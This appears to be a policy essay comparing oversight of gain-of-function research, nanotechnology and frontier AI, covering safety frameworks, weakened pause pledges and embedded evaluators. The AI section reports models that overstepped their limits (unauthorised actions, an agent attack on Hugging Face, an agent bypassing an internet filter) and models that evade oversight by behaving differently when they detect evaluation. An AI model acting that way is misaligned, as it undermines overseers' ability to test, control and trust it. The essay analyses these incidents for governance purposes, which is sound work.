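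A scientist whose project turns out to fit the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose funding, be excluded for up to five years and, according to the law firm summary on Mondaq, possibly face claims under the False Claims Act. These penalties are much the same as those under NSTM-6, the DNA screening policy.

The international rules go further than those of 2024. Agencies may not fund any life-sciences research in a "country of concern", even if it is harmless. Purely computational work, including the design of new forms of biological agents, remains legal and fundable unless it involves such a country or another listed foreign party. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory.

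### Supporters and virologists

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the ban as the first explicit one of its kind. Wain-Hobson welcomed it and expects it to stop experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the revival of the 1918 flu virus. He particularly liked the review of borderline cases, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will try.

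ASM (2026), the main American society for microbiologists, objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the difference between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research is ambiguous. It expects the ban to make the country worse at handling outbreaks. In CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Virologists also argue in Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research* that viruses constantly adapt to people in nature and that controlled experiments help scientists anticipate the changes.

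The complaint about vagueness is hard to dismiss. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test a drug, and this changes the range of hosts the virus can infect. Most such work should fall outside the ban because it poses little danger to society. But scientists have to make that judgement in advance, and they may sensibly drop a project because the whole university could lose its funding if they are wrong.

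Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but even he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. As a practical fix, RAND proposed in September that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that reviewers could apply consistently.

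In July 2025, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments under a presidential order. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research attacked the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

### Waiting for the agencies

Much therefore depends on the guidance that explains the definitions. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions, although another passage gives agencies until 16 January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The list of foreign countries, institutions and people of concern was also due in November.

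No guidance, review body or list appears to have become public by early December. A 17 November survey of recent policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarises the July document and mentions none of them, though some may exist without having attracted notice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that projects NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency's own requirements were ready. Meanwhile, scientists whose work would pass the new review can't get it reviewed, and some have been waiting since the summer of 2025.

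### Do funding rules reach private laboratories?

The rules cover some privately funded research, but not every private laboratory. A university with federal life-sciences funding must check all its research against the July policy's definitions, including projects that a company or foundation pays for. It must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year. The policy "strongly" encourages the university to stop the dangerous projects but doesn't require it to.

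A laboratory with no federal money has no duties under the policy. The U.S. government strongly encourages it to set up similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against it if it applies for federal funds. The warning might persuade a young biotechnology company that hopes for a government contract, but it gives a wealthy company that doesn't want one no reason to comply.

Even at universities, it is unclear which experiments fall under a funder's oversight. In 2022 Boston University researchers made a hybrid of two coronavirus strains, and NIH asked why they had not consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had supported some of the tools, and that the city's public health commission had approved them. NIH did not know about the work when the commission reviewed it.

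Laboratories with no public funding can escape official attention. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious diseases. No funding agency had any reason to know that it existed. The CDC reported no evidence of select agents there, and the business seems to have been making medical tests.

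The government concedes in the first footnote of its July policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations will need a new statute. An interagency group is to explore the options. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent review board, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. But his Risky Research Review Act would give that board power only over federal funding.

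The gap could be closed with kinds of law that already exist. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive must consent before anyone starts genetic modification work in the two highest risk classes, whoever funds it. In the United States, the select agent programme already sends inspectors into private laboratories, and Congress could expand the programme's short list of experiments that need permission. Congress would also need a rule for dangerous work on pathogens that are not select agents, and would have to define that work more clearly than the July policy does, because a vague definition is worse in a law that carries prison sentences.

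## What happened to voluntary rules for nanotechnology?

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA also became a model outside biology. In February 1999 a small group met in Monterey, California, to write similar rules for molecular machines that nobody had yet built. Meanwhile, companies were developing a different kind of nanotechnology that used tiny particles of familiar substances such as carbon, silver and titanium dioxide.

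Nanomachines and nanoparticles have little in common except their scale. The machines could in theory destroy most life on Earth, but they are hypothetical, so the voluntary rules for them have never had anything to apply to. Nanoparticles are already on sale, and the main concern is that they might be toxic to people who breathe them in or absorb them. Governments set up voluntary schemes for the particles, but few companies took part.

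### Drexler, Joy and Kurzweil

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the first danger, which became known as the "grey goo" problem, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules in place one at a time. He warned that some could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

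Drexler didn't want to stop the research, because he thought somebody would build assemblers anyway. He proposed developing them first in sealed laboratories, then using them to make "active shields". These automated defences would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. The shields would have to be ready before any dangerous replicators appeared.

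Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted a much broader retreat. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. A self-copying machine could keep spreading like a pathogen, and its maker might need knowledge more than rare materials. His remedy was "relinquishment", giving up whole lines of research that were too dangerous. He also distrusted the proposed defences. Freitas and Merkle quote his complaint that a shield against runaway replicators looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it.

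In October 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy that these technologies were inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil, 2000). He wanted researchers to give up only a few dangerous capabilities, above all machines' ability to copy themselves in a natural environment. An extract in the Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* also describes a "broadcast architecture", in which a machine cannot copy itself without codes from a secure central server.

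Kurzweil expected defensive technology to improve along with the dangers, and pointed to computer viruses as a precedent. This is the weakest part of his reply, because antivirus software improved as engineers learned from successful attacks, whereas a defence against grey goo might have to work the first time. But the voluntary halt Joy proposed also had a serious problem, since only those who ignored it would keep developing the technology. By late 2003 Joy himself was saying that society should "give the good guys a head start".

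### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing organised the Monterey workshop. The June 2000 version of their guidelines centres on the rule that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other rules are meant to ensure this. A machine could depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or stop working on a set date. Designers should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it, which would keep machines from evolving. Replicating systems should also leave an audit trail.

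The guidelines relied on incentives for compliance. Insurers could offer discounts to developers who certified that they followed the rules, and developers who refused to regulate themselves would not get access to advanced forms of the technology. Joy took part in discussions of a draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) later turned the rules into scorecards, on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had also relied on self-assessment, with poor results. The Foresight group had hoped that sponsors of nanotechnology research would adopt the guidelines, but Jacobstein admits that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

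Jacobstein's main precedent for the Foresight guidelines is the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which many privately funded laboratories followed even though they didn't have to. But NIH could withhold grants from most of the field, and scientists were already doing the experiments its guidelines covered. Foresight had no grants to withhold, and there were no replicators to inspect. The fact that no replicator has escaped therefore isn't evidence either way about whether Foresight's guidelines work.

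The guidelines' drafters were wary of treaties. They argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it. Evasion is a real problem for bans, but it is at least as serious for voluntary rules, which people can ignore without penalty. Jacobstein seems to have accepted part of this point. He hoped the guidelines would eventually become specific enough to support a law, with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties.

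### How much warning would there be?

In 2000 Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate whether anyone would notice runaway replication in time to stop it. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, starts with growth that nothing slows down. If the machines' total mass grows exponentially from *M*₀ to *M*, and *τ* is the time one machine needs to produce its own mass, the growth takes

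*t* = *τ* ln(*M*/*M*₀)

The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10^−18 kg. The carbon in all living things could supply about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of replicators. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these masses is about 76, so if *τ* is 100 seconds, the replicators would consume the biosphere in just over two hours.

Waste heat makes this much less likely. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules, so converting all 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter would release 5 × 10^23 joules. If the Earth's surface became 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10^16 watts more. At that rate, radiating the heat would take about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 20 months. Faster machines would make the planet hotter, so people would notice them sooner. Even if the surface reached the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about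 12 days.

Freitas called 20 months "plenty of advance warning", but the figure depends heavily on the machines being inefficient. Drexler thought some molecular manufacturing might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency, and thought a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would probably waste a lot of energy.

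His most worrying case is "grey dust", airborne machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. Instruments could detect them once they blocked about 1% of sunlight. With *τ* at 2,750 seconds, they would block all of it about 3.5 hours later. Because growth is exponential, an instrument a million times more sensitive would add only about 10.5 hours of warning.

Freitas proposes removing the dust by launching 88 kg of non-replicating machines from each of a million sites. They would spread a fine net and sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The sky would probably go dark before they finished, although the dust would then multiply more slowly because its particles would shade one another. The plan would work only if somebody had already built the defensive machines and stationed them around the world.

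Deliberate attacks would be harder to detect. An attacker's machines could multiply unnoticed and start destroying things only once they were numerous enough. Freitas suggests looking for them with about 10^21 monitoring devices, which would inspect nearly every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year. That would be even more intrusive than the surveillance Bostrom describes for biological weapons, and it would depend on the same technology it was meant to control.

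Freitas also recommended using satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that can forage for themselves. Software simulations would remain legal. The proposed moratorium was narrower than Joy's relinquishment, but Freitas did not explain who would enforce it.

### Does anyone need self-replicating machines?

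According to Foresight Institute's *drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, addressed the fear of grey goo in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. The paper proposed factories in which specialised molecular tools make parts and other machines join them into larger products. Such a factory could make more factories, but no individual tool could work outside one, which Jacobstein compares to a light bulb taken out of its socket.

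The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, lists five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny device. It would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprint, break down material it found, and build copies of itself. A factory tool needs only the last of these, and engineers would have to work hard to add the others. This is a good reason to think grey goo would not arise by accident, but it does much less to rule out a deliberate attack. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. They considered conventional weapons made in molecular factories a more pressing problem, because these would be easier to build and more attractive to governments.

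Kurzweil was not fully persuaded by the move away from self-replicating assemblers. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post recalling a dinner with him, reports his concern that the move was largely political and that people would still need such assemblers for defence. If he is right, the safest rule for manufacturers could leave society without that defence. But building replicators for defence would also create the danger that worried Joy.

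The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, doubted that assemblers could work. He argued that a molecular arm's "fingers" would be too fat to handle atoms in such a small space and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that cells contain molecular machines that build proteins from instructions. Smalley answered that those machines work in water, which limits what they can make. The two published their last exchange in 2003 without agreeing. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become.

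The dispute remains unresolved, mainly because nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described. Chemists have made DNA structures that copy themselves, but only from prepared ingredients. Bacteria show that self-replication is physically possible, but not that an artificial machine could consume almost anything and outcompete them. Biologists may produce something similar first. Mirror bacteria would be much closer to Drexler's "tough omnivorous" bacteria than any machine that exists today.

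### Who reported their nanomaterials?

Jacobstein wrote in 2006 that professional ethics, cultural norms and "soft law" were at least as effective as "hard law" in preventing unsafe practices. Governments soon tested a more modest version of this idea by asking companies to report the engineered nanomaterials they made.

Regulators needed the information because a substance can behave differently as a very small particle, and most chemical rules did not account for this. In the United States, for example, a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the official list usually did not count as a new chemical, so its maker could sell it without the review given to new chemicals.

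In September 2006, Britain's environment department asked companies and researchers to send it any data they already had on nanomaterials. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a similar stewardship programme in January 2008, and also invited companies to help produce new safety data. France made reporting compulsory in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year must declare it annually or risk a fine of up to €3,000. In 2017 the EPA issued its own compulsory rule, which requires a single report on each existing material and advance notice of new ones, but exempts most small companies.

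| Scheme | Legal duty | Who reported | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2006–08 | None | 11 companies and 2 academic bodies | 13 submissions |
| United States, 2008–09 | None | About 30 companies and trade groups | About 130 materials |
| France, first year (2013) | Annual declaration | More than 900 businesses and other bodies | Roughly 300 types of substance, in about 3,400 declarations |
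| United States, 2017 rule | One report per material | Makers and processors above a size limit | No annual count, because reports are not yearly |

The difference in participation between the French and British schemes exaggerates the effect of compulsion. About 80 times as many companies reported under the French law as under the British scheme, in a country of similar size. But France counted distributors as well as manufacturers, so several companies could declare the same material as it passed down the supply chain. Its register also includes carbon black and silica, which industry has used in large quantities for decades. The French scheme began several years later, which gave the market more time to grow.

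In 2009 the EPA compared the reports it had received under the American voluntary programme with a list of nanomaterials that were probably on the market, and estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of them. This comparison is cleaner because it doesn't depend on differences between countries or years. By not reporting, a company avoided spending staff time, risking the exposure of trade secrets and drawing a regulator's attention to its products.

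Companies were even less willing to pay for new research. Only four agreed to take part in the more demanding half of the American programme, and the EPA concluded that most were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. The French law got many more companies to report by making it a legal duty, but ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, later found that much of the information on the particles' properties and uses was missing or unusable. Regulators still had to check the reports and require tests to find out which materials were dangerous.

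The comparison is much less useful for preventing a catastrophe. All these schemes collected information from legitimate companies about products they wanted to sell. The likely harms from such products are fairly local and gradual, so a regulator has time to learn from the reports and tighten the rules. Someone building a replicator as a weapon would not report it, and even an honest laboratory could have an accident long before it had to report anything. Starting from one of Freitas's smallest replicators, a population that doubled every 100 seconds would pass the French threshold of 100 grams in about an hour and a half, but the declaration would not be due until the following year. A useful rule would have to apply before anyone built the machine, as Britain's consent requirement does for the riskiest genetic modification work.

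## Do AI developers keep their own safety promises?

Governments asked makers of nanomaterials for little more than information. The leading AI developers have volunteered much more, including promises to test their models for catastrophic capabilities and, in some cases, to stop work if their safeguards fall behind those capabilities. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and considered these promises the weakest in design, but included them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

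### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules that a company writes for itself. The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and specifies the safeguards a model with that capability will need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good framework also commits the company to pause development or release if those safeguards are not ready.

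Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons called CB-1. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, decided that it had reached this threshold, and released that model's successor to the general public only with stronger biology safeguards.

Anthropic is responsible for all of these steps, and an error in one can undo the others. Testing is also getting harder because recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, as Rost notes.

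### Three attempts to keep score

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

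Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The 16 companies averaged 17%, together earning about 8 of a possible 48 points, and 11 of them scored zero.

These figures do not prove that the companies broke their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for practices that a company had disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. The more damaging finding is that the public could not tell which companies had complied. The White House had set up no monitoring, and the commitments were often too vague to establish what counted as keeping them.

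Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the content of companies' promises, scoring 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better using practices that already exist.

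Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Promises this loose are easy to keep, since a company that has promised only to consider a pause can do so briefly and then continue development.

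The SaferAI scores cover only written frameworks, so a company with a thin one might still be careful in practice. The newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), also tries to judge conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The overall grade averages six categories, two of which appear in the table. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

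| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The French company Mistral objected to its last place, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. It also argued that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The first complaint is reasonable for some of the indicators, but the three Chinese companies also release open models, and all scored higher. Mistral had not published a safety framework. It also did not answer the institute's survey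 despite "many, many" requests, according to the institute's president, Max Tegmark (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer either.

Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. An F from this panel is therefore partly a judgement about how dangerous AI is. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Its most specific charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new texts, so it depends little on the graders' opinions.

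### What happened to Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's pledge was the best known of these. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The pledge impressed people because it applied regardless of what competitors did, which made it stronger than a promise to stop only when rivals stopped.

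In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company would still delay a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to a passage that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes from Axios. The new version also introduced published safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would continue and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

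This argument has some merit. A company that pauses alone removes only its own contribution to the risk, and it may also lose its influence over the others. Publishing a weaker promise is more honest than leaving a strong one in place that the company expects to break. But the new pledge lapses when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many capability tests. On that measure Anthropic has no lead, so the exception might already apply.

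Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's changes a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that such provisions could let companies lower their standards together without any of them breaking a rule, because each measures its own risk against its rivals' behaviour.

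Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute found that these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. Nobody had specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

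### Did companies hold back before or after harm?

The record for 2026 is better than the changes to the pledges might suggest. Companies gave up training time and at least one planned product, although no law required them to.

| What the company did | What prompted it | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos to a few trusted organisations, April | The model's skill at finding software flaws | Before |
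| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face | After |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments for several weeks, summer | Unauthorised actions by its models | After |
| OpenAI suspends most work that lets its top models use tools, September | An agent got past an internet filter during training | After a breach |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model failed internal safety tests | Before release, but after the summer's incidents |
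| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | A wish for better security and alignment | Before |

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, in which the company stopped training aimed at preparing models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A few days later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had become the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Both companies paused only after their systems had caused trouble outside the company.

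The September suspension was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quoted OpenAI's plan to halt all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, a judgement it made itself, as it had in August.

The shelved release is stronger evidence that internal rules can bind, because OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits its operators had set. OpenAI found the problem through testing before customers had the model, which is how a safety framework should work. However, it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. Whether that was a good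 result depends on whether the company had fixed the fault or merely grown impatient.

Anthropic also acted before any known harm when it limited Mythos to trusted organisations in April, because the model could expose software vulnerabilities to criminals. But a developer gives up much less by limiting who can use a finished model than by not building it, and Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public in June.

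In the clearest case of early restraint, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, denied that a security incident caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Dozens of technical staff have moved to this and other safety work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

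Six weeks is a significant delay in a close race, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it would have happened anyway. Anthropic also launched Fable 5.2 in November, the month it went public. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models while promising to slow down.

The longer interruptions to training mostly followed incidents. Companies in many industries learn this way, and a pause after an accident can prevent the next one, but it does little good if the first accident is a catastrophe.

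### Letting evaluators inside

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release. Apollo tests AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the Future of Life Institute had already found a similar gap at OpenAI, where outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

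After the summer's incidents, Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

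METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may then explain publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do need Anthropic's permission to publish.

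Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he still preferred six to none. The comparison is also weak because a bank cannot send its inspectors away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

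The access that evaluators have been given already falls somewhat short of what was promised. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Zvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's version as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". This is still much more than outsiders had a year earlier. Nobody will know how much this access is worth until an evaluator wants to publish something that the company would rather keep private.

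### The June order and the September accord

The US government has mostly asked for cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relied on developers to give the government access to their models voluntarily. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted the order to require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

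That same month, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Amodei's own company, Anthropic, to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, on national security grounds. According to NDTV, the government blocked foreign access to Mythos on 12 June and lifted the block on 30 June. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while assessments took place. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied and launched the model publicly on 9 July.

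OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but it had just seen what could happen to a rival's product. Similarly, nuclear operators took their own inspectors seriously partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety standard, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners and do not specify in advance which safeguards would be enough.

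On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Its follow-up has been quicker than that of the 2023 commitments. The White House created a Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting in October commissioned a report on AI risks and assigned an official to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety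 auditors. Outsiders can check whether a company meets that deadline, whereas the 2023 promises were often too vague to check. It will be harder to find out whether the auditors have enough access and are free to disclose what they find.

The accord also leaves out many developers. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed it. The other four, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, all release models that anyone can download.

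### Why developers ask for binding rules

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that voluntary action has some value because good practices spread as companies compete for staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It may work well for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress.

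He now wants Congress to make five things compulsory:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
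- The government could block training or deployment if capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safety.

His main reason is the weakest-link problem. He welcomed the White House accord but, according to InfoCom, argued that a single company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. That warning is striking from the head of such a company, particularly nine months after Anthropic weakened its own pledge because of its rivals.

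A law might make the waiting period longer than companies would choose on their own. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to consider. A company that waits 90 days alone gives its competitors a three-month advantage, but a rule that binds everyone leaves their relative positions much the same. The careful firm in the two-firm example had the same reason to want an enforceable agreement. Anthropic may also have practical reasons to start with a short trial.

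OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its conduct has been less consistent. The Future of Life Institute had complained earlier that what leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said publicly did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation.

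Critics suspect that Anthropic has selfish motives as well. Axios predicted in June that opponents would accuse it of using strict rules to protect its position, or frightening scenarios to advertise its products. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Large developers can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones, just as large DNA suppliers can more easily afford screening. But some of Amodei's proposals would be expensive for Anthropic too. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the new rules. A company seeking only protection from competitors or lawsuits would probably have asked for the opposite.

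Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects even a pause, because he fears authoritarian states would build such systems first and believes careful companies can build them safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this, which is another promise only Anthropic could enforce.

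Zvi supports much of the plan but suspects that companies could easily game compulsory risk reports. A reluctant company could technically comply while revealing little, so the rules' effectiveness would depend on who audits the reports and what happens after a bad one. According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious bills under consideration by early December that would let the government block dangerous models, but it had passed none.

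## What do AI safety laws compel, and do they work?

Congress has not acted on Amodei's proposals, but developers of the most capable models already face some binding rules. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. These laws require developers to assess the dangers of their models, disclose how they manage those dangers and report serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

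### Four laws compared

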